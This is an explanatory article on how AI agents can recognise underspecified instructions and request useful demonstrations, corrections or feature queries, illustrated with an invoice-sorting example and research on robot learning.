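# How an AI Agent Should Ask for a Better Example When Its Instructions Fall Short

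## What it means for instructions to fall short

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as moving files, filling in forms or steering a robot arm. People instruct an agent with words, examples or both. These instructions often fit more than one way of behaving, and the agent must then either guess or ask. Researchers in robotics, human–computer interaction and, more recently, language models (the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude) study how an agent should ask.

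Suppose an office agent sorts invoices for a firm that keeps its books in pounds. The bookkeeper has given it one demonstration, meaning that she did all or part of the task so the agent could learn from it. In the recording, she drags an invoice for 1,400 euros from a supplier the firm has never used to a folder named "Review". Tomorrow the agent has to file forty more invoices on its own.

At least three rules fit the recording. The bookkeeper may send invoices to Review when they are in a foreign currency, when they are over 1,000, or when they come from a new supplier. Combinations of these rules fit too. All three rules would send the recorded invoice to Review, but they give different results for a 300-pound invoice from a new supplier or a 5,000-pound one from the firm's landlord, and the agent cannot tell from the recording what to do with either. The task is underspecified, meaning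 that the instructions and examples so far fit more than one behaviour. Currency, amount and supplier are features, or measurable aspects of the task, and the agent does not know which of them matters.

Suppose the bookkeeper gives a second demonstration by filing a 2,200-dollar invoice from another new supplier in Review. The invoice is foreign, large and from a new supplier, so all three rules already predicted Review. It eliminates none of them, and neither would a hundred more like it. A 300-pound invoice from a new supplier would be more useful because it is neither foreign nor large. If it goes to Review, and one of the three simple rules is correct, it must be the new-supplier rule. If it goes to the ordinary folder, the new-supplier rule is wrong, and a 300-euro invoice from a familiar supplier will decide between the other two.

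This is why "please give me more examples" is a poor request. The bookkeeper cannot see which rules the agent is deciding between, so she has no reason to pick the 300-pound invoice. She will take whichever invoice is on top of the pile or, worse, a clear case for Review, and the clearest cases have every warning sign at once. Only the agent can work out where its candidate rules disagree, but a vague request leaves that work to the bookkeeper.

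### What an agent can ask for

A person can help the agent by giving a demonstration, or by giving a correction, which changes something the agent did or proposed into what it should have been. They can also judge the agent's behaviour without changing it, or say outright what matters. The agent has to ask for each of these differently.

| Request | What the agent does | With the invoices |
|---|---|---|
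| Demonstration query | Sets a situation and asks the person to show what to do in it | "Here is a 300-pound invoice from a supplier you haven't used before. Please file it as you normally would." |
| Request for a correction | Acts or proposes, and asks the person to put right what is wrong | "I have sorted these five invoices. Please move any that are in the wrong folder." |
| Label query | Shows or describes one behaviour and asks whether it is right | "I would put this 300-pound invoice from a new supplier in Review. Is that right?" |
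| Preference query | Shows two or more behaviours and asks which is better | "Here are two ways of sorting the same five invoices. Which do you prefer?" |
| Feature query | Asks whether or how one aspect of the task matters | "Does the currency of an invoice affect whether it goes to Review?" |

The boundaries depend somewhat on the task. With only two folders, the agent can work out where the invoice belongs from a "no" to the label query, so a correction would add nothing, though it would add a good deal with twelve. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) makes a similar distinction between corrective feedback, which is about how a robot can improve, and evaluative feedback, which is only about how well it did. Answers to label and preference queries are evaluative. The answer to a feature query is neither, because it describes the bookkeeper's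 rule and so covers every future invoice, provided she can put the rule into words.

### Learning from demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations means training an agent on records of people doing a task. In the most direct version, behaviour cloning, the agent learns to predict what the person did in each situation. This gives it a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. In the other main version, the agent uses the records to estimate a reward function, a formula that scores behaviour by how well it matches what the person wants. It then chooses the actions that score highest.

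For the invoices, a simple reward function might give the act of filing in Review this score:

score = w₁ × foreign + w₂ × large + w₃ × new − b

Each of the three features is 1 if it holds of the invoice and 0 if it does not. The weights express how much each feature matters, and b is the cost of a reviewer's time. The agent files an invoice in Review whenever the score is above zero. All three features of the recorded invoice equal 1, so the agent can conclude only that w₁ + w₂ + w₃ is greater than b. That could hold with all the weight on currency, on amount, or on supplier. The 2,200-dollar invoice gives the same inequality. The 300-pound invoice from a new supplier gives a new one that involves only w₃.

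In the cases so far, the person finishes teaching before the agent starts work. In interactive imitation learning, the person is available while the agent acts, and the agent learns from their interventions and answers. *I3L* (2026), which describes a system for teaching mobile robots, gives the usual reason for this: a policy trained on a fixed set of demonstrations is vulnerable to compounding errors in situations the demonstrations don't cover.

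Much of this work descends from DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) to address a weakness in behaviour cloning. A cloned learner that errs with probability ε in the situations an expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps, because one mistake takes it to a situation the expert never visited, where it has no training and errs again. With ε at 1 per cent and T at 100, that allows a mistake at every step. In each round of DAgger, the learner runs its own policy, the expert supplies the right action for each state the learner reached, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. Total error then grows in proportion to T instead of T², as long as the expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action. In a kart-racing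 game with a human expert, behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps from the expert, because the laps were too alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, at one lap per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after fifteen rounds.

The kart learner had seen no examples from the edge of the track, whereas the invoice agent has a good example that fits too many rules. But both need examples from situations the teacher would not have chosen unprompted. DAgger gets them by having the teacher label every state the learner visits, which would be too many requests for a bookkeeper to tolerate.

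According to *RoboCopilot* (2025), people find it hard to supply the right action after the fact, especially for robot manipulation, and later methods let them take the controls during the run instead. In the formal set-up of *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026), the record of each moment holds the robot's action and, if the teacher intervened, the teacher's action. *Pixel-UMI* (2026) distinguishes methods by who decides when the person intervenes. In human-gated methods, the operator chooses when to take over, while in robot-gated methods, the robot requests an intervention when a situation looks novel or risky, within a limit on the person's time. Only robot-gated methods involve a request, and the time limit forces the robot to be selective about when to make one.

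### Recorded skills in 2026

Until recently, few people outside a laboratory taught computers by demonstration. Researchers have pursued "programming by demonstration" since the mid-1980s. But the macro recorders that resulted, as Vaughan recounts in *Record and Replay* (2026), repeated literal clicks and failed when anything on the screen moved. On 18 June 2026 OpenAI released a feature called Record & Replay in its Codex app. The user performs a task once on a Mac, and Codex writes a skill, a file of instructions that the agent can reuse for that task. By late August, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT can learn your repetitive tasks by watching you*, the feature worked in ChatGPT too. Anthropic released its own version, Record a skill, in July for its desktop agent Claude Cowork. Sood (2026), in *Forget prompts*, listed a bookkeeper's task, organising invoices in a spreadsheet, among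 the jobs a user might record.

Judging by the two companies' own instructions, neither product asks her about what the recording left open. In Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the user records the screen, clicks, typing and voice for up to about ten minutes. Claude then proposes a new skill or an update to an old one, which the user can accept or dismiss. Anthropic advises people to talk while they work so that Claude can learn why they skip a step or how they choose between options. OpenAI's *Record & Replay* instructs users to state their goal and any inputs that may vary before recording, and to refine the draft afterwards to include "hidden preferences" such as naming conventions and decision points. Either agent may still ask follow-up questions, since users can keep talking to it, but the documented process relies on users to notice their own hidden preferences, which they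 usually leave out because they seem too obvious to mention.

This is a little odd, as both companies have their systems ask questions elsewhere. Anthropic's *How to create a skill with Claude through conversation* says that when a user builds a skill in conversation instead of by recording, Claude asks when they would need the skill and what makes the output good. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* record that setup questions were added to workspace agents, a separate feature.

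Artificial Corner's *Before You Create a Claude Skill, Read This* describes a skill that the writer made by recording how to rename gym videos by exercise, weight and repetitions. The skill handled ordinary videos but made mistakes on two kinds that the recording had not covered: lifts with a bar, whose 20 kilograms never appear on screen, and pull-ups, which involve no weight. The writer fixed both by running the skill, correcting its mistakes and having Claude add the corrections to the skill. This approach works for renaming videos but is less attractive when a wrong guess could mean paying an invoice that someone should have checked.

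*Work2Skill* (2026) illustrates the same gap with the request "submit my reimbursement", which doesn't specify which internal portal to use, which receipts to attach or what to check first. Its agent turns a recording into a skill by separating the rules of the workflow from details specific to that occasion, and it can replay the video as often as needed. Where the recording doesn't settle a point, the agent must add either a run-time check or an explicit limitation to the skill. This is more honest than guessing silently, but no one supplies the missing fact.

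The skills carry over to some extent. *Work2Skill* tested them on 64 altered tasks, such as a flight booking with a new destination, date and seat preference. Across four models, mean scores were 3.9 to 8.6 points out of 100 higher with a skill than without one. The best of the four, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, earned full credit on 55 per cent of the altered tasks, up from 45 per cent without a skill. Stronger models have appeared since, and an agent can fail such a task for many reasons besides ambiguity, so the remaining 45 per cent doesn't measure how much a question would have helped.

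Other systems do bring a person back in. In *AppAgent-Claw* (2026), a reviewer checks each recording before anyone reuses it and confirms which typed inputs can safely change, though the reviewer can be another agent. The system in *Just Like This* (El Alaoui, Bigham and Rekimoto, 2026) goes further and makes a true demonstration query. When a user designing a 3D scene asks for a door on a gate, the system replies, "Show me how it opens." The user traces the swing with a hand, and the system previews the result. In the study, twelve participants declared 89 per cent of trials complete with the full system, against 47 per cent with speech alone. But the full system also let people point and gesture whenever they liked, and the study did not isolate the effect of the request. Earlier systems cited in *Just Like This* also requested demonstrations, both of robot skills and of concepts in a graphical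 interface.

### The steps of a request

To make a good request, the invoice agent has to work out what is missing before it writes to the bookkeeper. It has to notice that several rules fit her recording and that they give different results for invoices it will probably meet. Many current agents guess instead. An agent that doesn't guess chooses a kind of help by weighing what it would learn against the trouble to her. It then picks the case to ask about, here the 300-pound invoice rather than the 2,200-dollar one. It words the request so that she can tell what it wants and why, and sends it while an answer is still useful, preferably before forty invoices have gone to the wrong place. When she answers, the agent checks the answer, since she may have misread the question or filed the invoice in a hurry. Developers have to train agents to do all this without prompting, and then test whether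 they do it well.

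## Working out what is missing

The recording left the invoice agent with three rules to choose from. Instructions can fall short in other ways too, and each needs different help, so an agent that notices a gap also has to work out what kind it is.

### Five sorts of gap

Sometimes the goal is unclear. "Deal with the supplier invoices" could mean file them, pay them or query them. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) give the example of a user who tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. They distinguish this from ambiguity in the wording, because the same sentence can be clear in one context and underspecified in another. Just before the agent acts, their program, ProvenanceGuard, tries to trace the agent's choice of tool, the values it has filled in and its reading of the request to evidence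 in the request, the tool's documentation or earlier steps. If it finds none, the agent is guessing. On one benchmark, the error rate on misaligned actions was 44.3 per cent when a language model simply judged each action, and tracing cut it to 2.1 per cent. On another, tracing cut it only from 32.4 to 18.7 per cent.

People may also leave a constraint unstated. The bookkeeper would not think to say that no invoice should go through twice. Likewise, someone who tells an agent to delete old documents to free up space does not mean active projects or files without a backup. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives this last example and reports that the best of 16 models met every unstated requirement in only 48.3 per cent of scenarios.

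The agent can often find such constraints by itself. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 100 exchanges between users and coding agents. In 56 per cent of them, the initial instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52 per cent from the project itself. In the main example, a shop's checkout keeps timing out and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most timed-out payments in fact went through, so a plain retry would charge those customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so asking them wouldn't reveal it. An agent should therefore read the logs before it asks anyone, though nearly half of the added requirements in these exchanges still had to come from the user.

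In other cases the agent knows the goal but not the method. For example, it may need to split the landlord's invoice between two cost centres but be unable to find how to do so in the accounting software. *ADEPTS* (2025) treats this sort of check as more basic than detecting missing information: an agent should first be able to tell whether its body, senses and actions allow the task at all. *AgentAsk* (2025) lists a "capability gap", with signs such as a missing tool, as its own reason to ask, although there the agent asks another agent, not a person. Stating the goal more clearly does not help an agent in this position. A demonstration may help if the agent lacks only the know-how, but not if it lacks access to the software.

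The examples can miss a situation, as the bookkeeper's did when they included no small invoice from a new supplier. Or the agent may have no concept for what the person cares about. Suppose the bookkeeper moves a £200 invoice from the landlord into Review because the bank details differ from last month's. The agent considers only currency, amount and supplier, and no weighting of those three features explains what she did.

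### Features that vary between demonstrations

Someone who teaches a robot arm to carry coffee across a table has to keep the cup upright and low while staying clear of a laptop and a bystander. With so much to manage at once, she may concentrate on the cup and not control how close it passes to the laptop. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) propose a method for detecting this, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying.

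The method uses a linear reward like the invoice score, with a weight θᵢ for each feature i. It also gives the person a rationality parameter βᵢ for each feature, a number that expresses how reliably her behaviour follows what she wants on that feature. The probability that she produces a path τ is

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the path, k is the number of features and ∝ means "is proportional to". High-scoring paths are more likely, especially where β is high.

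β and θ appear in the formula only as a product. Suppose the laptop matters a lot to her, with a weight θ of 3, but she did not attend to it, so β is 0. Now suppose she attended carefully, with β at 5, but does not care about the laptop, so θ is 0. The product is 0 in both cases, and the formula gives each path the same probability in both. More demonstrations of the same kind therefore cannot show whether she does not care or did not attend. Standard methods in effect assume that she does not care. They learn a weight near zero, and the robot then carries coffee right past the laptop.

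What the agent can find is which features have this problem. A feature that the person controls should take similar values in every demonstration, while one that she ignores will drift. So the agent computes each feature's variance over the n demonstrations, with φ̄ᵢ as the mean:

σᵢ² = [(φᵢ(τ₁) − φ̄ᵢ)² + … + (φᵢ(τₙ) − φ̄ᵢ)²] / (n − 1)

Tilt and distance naturally vary by different amounts, so a raw variance means little. Merker and colleagues build two reference distributions for each feature, one for demonstrators who attend to it and one for those who don't. They take every possible subset of the features and simulate a demonstrator with β set to 80 for the features in the subset and 0 for the rest. They draw ten of each simulated demonstrator's 20 demonstrations at random, record the variances, and repeat this 500 times. They then fit chi-squared curves to the results, which the agent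 can use to find how probable an observed variance is under either condition.

The last step compares whole sets of features. Let U be a set that the demonstrations may have left underspecified, and let oᵢ be 0 if feature i is in U and 1 if it is not. Then

P(U | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(U) × P(σ₁² | o₁) × … × P(σₖ² | oₖ)

and the agent picks the set with the highest posterior probability. Say the laptop's variance is eight times as probable if she ignored it as if she attended to it, while the variance of each other feature is four times as probable if she attended. With equal prior probabilities, the set that contains only the laptop beats the empty set by eight to one, and beats the set of laptop and table height by four to one.

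Merker and colleagues point out that the number of sets grows exponentially, from 16 with four features to 256 with eight. But because the formula multiplies one term per feature, an agent whose prior doesn't link the features could get the same answer by checking each feature separately. Comparing sets is useful only if the agent's prior is that people tend to neglect certain features together.

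A bigger worry is that features nobody cares about will also vary widely. The robot's path passes an apple or a fork at many different distances, and asking about each would waste the person's time. So before any of these calculations, a language model, GPT-5.2, uses a description of the task to label each feature 1 or 0. A feature gets a 1 only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome. Doubtful features get a 0, and the agent drops all features labelled 0.

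This filter uses common sense to fill in part of the missing evidence, and the request supplies the rest. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that take it into account, which should raise β for that feature. If the person then keeps the arm well away from the laptop, the earlier variation came from inattention. If the distance still varies, she probably does not care about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters. This would be a feature query, and it might well be quicker.

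### How well the detection works

The main simulation used a seven-jointed arm and four features: distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to a person, and how upright the cup was. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations with β set to 0 for one or two of the features, then up to five more on whichever features the robot named. The researchers scored the learned reward by calculating the true reward of the 20 test paths it ranked highest. They compared the method with robots that asked about random features and with an "oracle" with perfect knowledge of which features the demonstrator had neglected.

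With one neglected feature, the method beat random asking in all four cases and came close to the oracle. When that feature was the cup, the person or the laptop, the method recovered faster and ended higher than random asking. Table height left less room for improvement, because paths that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. With two neglected features, the method still beat random asking, by a margin that depended on the pair. When Merker and colleagues added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions, the method with its filter matched or beat random asking throughout. The task description mentioned a fragile cup and a person right beside the table, which presumably made filtering easier.

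These are good results, but the simulated demonstrators follow the same formula that the detector assumes. Real people do not switch their attention fully on or off for a whole session, although the method assumes they do. Features also do not vary independently, since steering away from a person may bring the arm closer to a laptop. In the user study, the robot always named the right feature, so the evidence for the detection step comes only from simulation.

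The filter works from what a typical person would want, so the agent will never ask about an unusual preference, even though those are the preferences it is least likely to guess.

The most serious difficulty for the invoice agent is that the method treats low variance as a sign of attention. The bookkeeper's two invoices were alike on all three features, so each variance is zero and the method would rate all three as well taught. Merker and colleagues themselves mention constant features as a source of underspecification, but variance cannot reveal that underspecification. The commercial products start from a single recording, for which the formula divides by zero. An office agent would do better to list the rules that fit the examples and look for cases where those rules give different results.

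### When several actions look equally good

An agent can find such cases by checking how close its best options are. *PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a robot that moves blocks on a table. Given an instruction such as "pick the red block", the robot's model produces a heat map with a value for each point where it might grasp. PARTNR finds the peaks in the map, rescales their values so they add up to one, and asks for a demonstration if the highest is below a threshold. In one example, the red block's peak was 0.45 and the orange block's was 0.39, which is close enough that the robot might ask.

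The threshold adapts to the user. The user says what share of its would-be failures the robot should catch by asking, 90 per cent in the experiments, and the program adjusts the threshold according to how it has done over the last 50 decisions. (As printed, the rule lowers the threshold after missed failures, which would make the robot ask less often. Presumably the sign is a slip.)

A scripted expert served as the teacher, and each test consisted of 300 commands. The robot succeeded 62.7 per cent of the time with 1,500 demonstrations collected in advance, and 80.3 per cent when half of the 1,500 came from interaction instead. On colours absent from the initial training, the interactive robot succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time and the other 16.7 per cent, but only the interactive robot ever trained on those colours. Luijkx and colleagues did not include a robot that asked at random moments,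 so it is unclear how much the ambiguity signal contributed beyond practice during the task. As with DAgger, that practice gave the robot examples of how to recover from mistakes, such as putting a block in the wrong bowl.

Close scores also have several possible causes. The user may want a particular one of two red blocks, so the goal is unclear. The robot may be unable to tell orange from red because it has never seen orange before. Or there may be two red blocks and either will do, in which case the robot shouldn't ask. PARTNR requests a demonstration in every case. But a missing concept may not produce close scores. For example, an agent that knows nothing about bank details will confidently file the landlord's invoice in the ordinary folder.

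### When no known feature explains a correction

In that case the clue comes afterwards, when the bookkeeper moves the invoice and the agent cannot account for it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, turn this into a test. They use one rationality parameter β for the person's behaviour as a whole, and the robot estimates it together with the weights, keeping a joint belief b(θ, β). If the robot's features cover what she wants, her behaviour will look nearly optimal under some set of weights, and β for those weights will be high. If they don't, she will look erratic whatever the weights. The robot can raise a flag when

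for every θ, the most probable β given θ is less than ε

where ε is a threshold that the developer chooses. The weights need a fixed overall size for this to work. Otherwise the robot could double every weight and halve β without changing any prediction, and a low β would tell it nothing.

For physical corrections the robot needs an answer quickly, so it uses a short cut. When someone pushes the arm with force u, the robot works out the smallest push u* that would have changed its known features by the same amount. It then estimates

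β̂ = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

where k is the number of dimensions in which a push can act and λ is the cost of the person's effort. A person who wants the cup closer to the table pushes straight down. Her push is close to the smallest one that would do, so β̂ is large. If she is trying to level the cup, and the robot knows only about distance to the table, most of her effort looks wasted and β̂ is small.

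Bobu and colleagues tried the full test on demonstrations from twelve people. When the task was to avoid a laptop, which the robot had a feature for, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave a high β on the right weights. When the task was to keep the cup away from the person's own body, which the robot had no feature for, its belief correctly spread over all the weights at the lowest values of β.

But when the researchers changed the starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot concluded with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. This is worse than ignorance, because nothing shows the robot that it is missing something. If the landlord's invoice with the new bank details had also been in euros, the invoice agent would have attributed the correction to the currency and looked no further. Bobu and colleagues expect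 the problem to grow as robots acquire more features, since one of them will usually fit. They think only more input, and more varied input, can expose the mistake. Language models are probably especially prone to it, because they can find a reason for almost anything.

The test can also suggest that a concept is missing when it isn't, so one puzzling example isn't enough evidence. When people showed the robot how to keep the cup near the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula favoured lowering it at once. As a result, a single demonstration gave no clear answer even though the robot had the right feature, while all twelve demonstrations together gave a clear one.

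In a further study with twelve people, a robot that discounted corrections it could not explain ended closer to the desired behaviour than one that learned from every correction. It did no worse on corrections it could explain. However, it only discounted the puzzling corrections and did not ask about them.

An agent should check whether an old concept has stopped working before it asks someone to teach it a new one. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that learned to avoid a laptop in one place and now meets it in another. A person pushes the arm away, and none of the robot's existing features explains the push. The robot shifts both its own path and the corrected one by the distance the laptop has moved, as if the laptop were still in its old place, and tests the features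 again. In the paper's example, the laptop feature falls from 20.13 to 18.6 between the two shifted paths, while a vase feature stays at zero. The laptop feature therefore explains the push, and the robot moves it to the new position without asking for help. It asks for data on a new feature only when no shifted feature works. A robot that skipped this check would keep learning new laptop features, which would give it more ways to misinterpret a correction. The demonstration was a small simulation with two objects, and it assumed that each correction concerns only one feature.

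People's corrections often break that assumption. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that dragging an arm away from a laptop also changes its posture, lengthens its path and moves it away from the table's edge. They instead replay the robot's motion unchanged while the person moves the objects, so only the object that moved can explain the edit. When a cup stood next to the laptop, none of their models learned from arm movements that the laptop was the thing to avoid, but one learned this when the laptop was moved instead. The researchers generated these examples themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would find this natural. The equivalent for the bookkeeper would be two copies of the landlord's invoice that differ only in their bank details.

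### Separating doubt about the request from doubt about the action

Language-model agents seldom have an explicit list of features and weights, and developers who use a model through a company's interface usually cannot inspect its workings. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, instead has the model write down two numbers at each step. Request uncertainty is 0 if the goal settles every detail, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice where the user probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. Action confidence is the model's estimate that its next action will help, given its current understanding of the goal. The agent must ask for clarification when request uncertainty is 0.5 or higher. A single confidence score would not distinguish a vague request from a hard task, and asking about the goal helps only when the request is vague.

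Matsnev tested this on simulated online shopping and household chores, after removing details such as the colour of a product or the object to be moved from half the tasks. The agents asked for clarification in general, not for examples, and an agent that asked about an underspecified task received the original, complete instruction. The measure was F1, which combines the share of an agent's questions that were needed with the share of underspecified tasks that it asked about. Averaged over five models, F1 was 0.46 for shopping and 0.68 for chores. Agents that reported only a single confidence figure scored 0.18 and 0.39.

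This is less impressive than it sounds, because with half the tasks underspecified, an agent that asked every time would score about 0.67. Only one of the five models, GLM-4.7, beat that score on the shopping tasks. On average, the models correctly judged whether to ask in 49 per cent of the shopping tasks, which is about chance, and in 68 per cent of the chores.

Reporting two numbers may also make agents worse at the task. Over five benchmarks and all five models, mean task success was 28.6 per cent with a single confidence figure and 27.0 per cent with the two numbers. That difference could be chance, but GPT-5.1 fell from 32.1 to 19.2 per cent on a set of website tasks. Matsnev calls this effect "capability dilution" and found that some agents spent much of their reasoning on whether the goal was clear and little on what to do. The action-confidence figures were also too high for every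 model and method. Newer models still struggle with incomplete instructions. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate dropped by 53 points when it received a partial instruction instead of a full one.

The distinction between the two kinds of doubt is sound, but a model's own report of them is weak evidence. The agent gets stronger evidence by tracing each choice back to its source, as ProvenanceGuard does.

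### From the gap to the help

None of these methods covers all five gaps, so an agent would have to combine them. It makes sense to start with checks that need nothing from the person, such as reading the files or seeing whether a known feature has only moved. The table pairs each gap with its most useful sign and the help that could fill it.

| What is missing | A sign of it | Help that could fill it |
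|---|---|---|
| A clear goal | Nothing in the request or its context favours one reading over another | A direct question about the aim, or a preference query between finished results |
| A constraint | Records that conflict with the literal instruction, or a step that the agent cannot undo | The agent's own search of files and logs, then a feature query, or a label query on the planned action |
| A method | The goal is clear, but action confidence is low or a tool is missing | A demonstration of the difficult step, or access to the tool |
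| A situation in the examples | Rules that fit the examples disagree about a new case, several actions score about the same, or a relevant feature varies widely between demonstrations | A demonstration query or label query in that situation, with a feature query first if the feature may not matter |
| A concept | Repeated corrections that no known feature explains, even after allowing for objects that have moved | The person's own description of what matters, or pairs of examples that differ only in that respect |

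## What each kind of help tells the agent and costs the person

An agent can usually fill a gap with more than one kind of help. If the invoice agent doesn't know where to file a 300-pound invoice from a new supplier, it can ask the bookkeeper to file it, ask whether it belongs in Review, or ask whether it matters that a supplier is new. The first two requests settle where this invoice goes. A "yes" to the third is relevant to every future invoice but may not settle this one, because a new supplier might matter only when the amount is large.

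The requests also take different amounts of the bookkeeper's time and effort. Most experiments on this use robots or games, so some of the numbers apply to an office better than others.

### What people ask when they are the learner

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) first had people take the robot's place as the learner. Twelve participants learned four tasks with coloured blocks, circles and bins, each a disguised version of an everyday activity such as making a sandwich or adding salt. For each task, they watched two recorded demonstrations, asked the experimenter at least three questions and then did the task themselves from a new starting arrangement. They averaged about 41 questions each in a 25-minute session. Of these questions, 82 per cent were feature queries, 14 per cent were label queries and 4 per cent were demonstration queries.

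The feature queries took four forms. In the bookkeeper's office they would be "Does an invoice have to be foreign to go to Review?" (35 per cent of feature queries), "Does the currency matter?" (28 per cent), "Can an invoice in pounds go to Review?" (27 per cent) and "Which currencies go to Review?" (10 per cent). A question about a particular value can settle more than a question about relevance. If the bookkeeper says that invoices in pounds can go to Review, the simple currency rule is wrong. The answer "yes, the currency matters" still allows any rule that combines currency with something else.

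Demonstrations may teach more than the 4 per cent suggests, because the participants already had two for each task and could replay the videos whenever they liked. They mostly needed to know which details of the videos mattered, which they could find out with a feature query. The same is true of the invoice agent once it has a recording, but not of an agent that has seen nothing or doesn't know how to do the task at all. Cakmak and Thomaz did not report whether people who asked more feature queries did the tasks better.

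Even with a shared language, people often needed more than words to say which feature they meant. About 59 per cent of feature queries came with an action or a gesture. One person tried several grips on a block while asking whether the grip mattered, and another held up a green circle while asking whether the top layer had to be green. These actions and gestures were more common in tasks about how to move than in tasks about the end result, presumably because movements are harder to describe. Similarly, an office agent could highlight the currency on an invoice while asking about it.

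### Quick answers and what they leave out

In their second experiment, Cakmak and Thomaz had 18 people teach a humanoid robot called Simon by moving its arm. The participants demonstrated each of three skills twice: pouring cereal, adding salt to a salad and pouring a soft drink. Simon then asked two questions about each skill. For the cereal, it poured and asked whether it could do the task that way. For the salt, it moved its hand to an unusual starting point and asked for a demonstration from there. For the drink, it asked whether to keep the bottle's starting angle and whether it could pour from different heights.

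| | Label query (cereal) | Feature query (drink) | Demonstration query (salt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's mean time to ask | 14.1 s | 9.6 s | 7.4 s |
| Person's mean time to answer | 3.3 s | 7.2 s | 24.1 s |
| People who ranked it smartest | 3 | 13 | 2 |
| People who ranked it easiest to answer | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| People who ranked it most informative | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Demonstration queries took longest to answer because people had to do the task again. People answered label queries faster than feature queries, but this difference is less certain. A few people, none of them native English speakers, did not understand a feature query, and the experimenter had to repeat it. Without those cases, the mean answer to a feature query took 4.1 seconds. Simon also had to act out a whole pour for each label query, so question and answer together took 17.4 seconds, against 16.7 for a feature query and 31.4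 for a demonstration query. An office agent would avoid this delay because it can display a proposed filing at once.

Of the three rankings, only the smartness ranking clearly differed from chance (p = 0.001). Votes this uneven on ease would occur by chance about one time in five, so ten votes out of 18 is weak evidence that people find label queries easiest.

Even the result for smartness is hard to interpret, because each kind of question always went with the same skill. People may have liked feature queries, or they may just have liked those two questions about the drink. One of the cereal pours tipped the box too early, which made the answer obvious and probably made the question look easy and stupid. Cakmak and Thomaz also wrote all six questions in advance, so Simon's feature queries were about things a person would recognise, such as height. A robot that had to find its own features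 might have asked about its gripper's rotation around the x-axis. Simon learned nothing from the answers, so the experiment cannot show which kind of question would have improved its pouring most, and the participants disagreed about that.

The replies do show that a yes/no question can miss useful information. Seventeen of the 18 people answered the label queries with a plain yes or no, and 15 did so for the feature queries. Some had more to say but saved it for the questionnaire because they doubted that the robot would understand. One had told Simon yes, then wrote that this "would only work for a full box of cereal". A robot that relied on that yes would go on to pour half-empty boxes the same way. A "no" can be even less useful, since it doesn't identify which part of the pour was wrong. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that the robot should perform one part at a time and ask after each.

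Label queries can still cover cases that demonstrations miss. In one query, the robot Simon poured cereal from a direction that no participant had used, probably because the arm was awkward to hold there. It was a good way to pour, but Simon would not have learned that from demonstrations alone.

### When telling works better than showing

A feature query asks the person to put part of a rule into words, so it helps to know when words teach better than examples. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 208 pairs of people in an online game. The learner steered a figure around a field of objects, some of which added a point and others subtracted one. The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, and a hidden rule about these features determined their values. The teacher could see the values. After each of ten rounds, teachers in one group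 typed messages to the learner, while teachers in the other replayed the round as the learner watched.

Both methods worked when a single feature determined the value. As the rules became more complex, all learners did worse, but those who could only watch fell further behind. They also tended to infer a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence for this was weaker. For example, a learner who sees the teacher collect mostly triangles may decide that all triangles are good.

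The bookkeeper's rule could be just as awkward. She might want foreign invoices over 1,000 and anything from a new supplier to go to Review. She can say that in one sentence, but she might have to file as many as eight invoices to show it, one for each combination of the three features.

Words had this advantage only when the teacher could see what the learner saw. In a further experiment with 284 pairs, some teachers could see which objects were good but not their colour, shape or fill. These teachers resorted to messages such as "first 3 positive", and their learners learned less of the rule. Demonstrations worked about as well as before. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) had reported the same pattern with an earlier version of the game. Learners who received typed messages averaged 100 when the teacher could see the features and 59 when the teacher could not, the same as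 people with no teacher. Learners who received demonstrations averaged 98 when the teacher could see the features and 105 when the teacher could not.

The bookkeeper and her agent may also see different things. She sees an invoice's logo and layout, while the agent may work from a table of fields that another program extracted. Describing invoices as "the ones with the blue logo" would not help it. It could still learn from watching her file them, as long as something in its table distinguishes those invoices from the rest.

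The learner has to work out what a demonstration is meant to teach. When the rules were moderately complex, teachers who gave demonstrations rated the game easy, but their learners rated it hard. In three quarters of the demonstrations, teachers played well by collecting as many points as possible, which doesn't necessarily teach the rules well.

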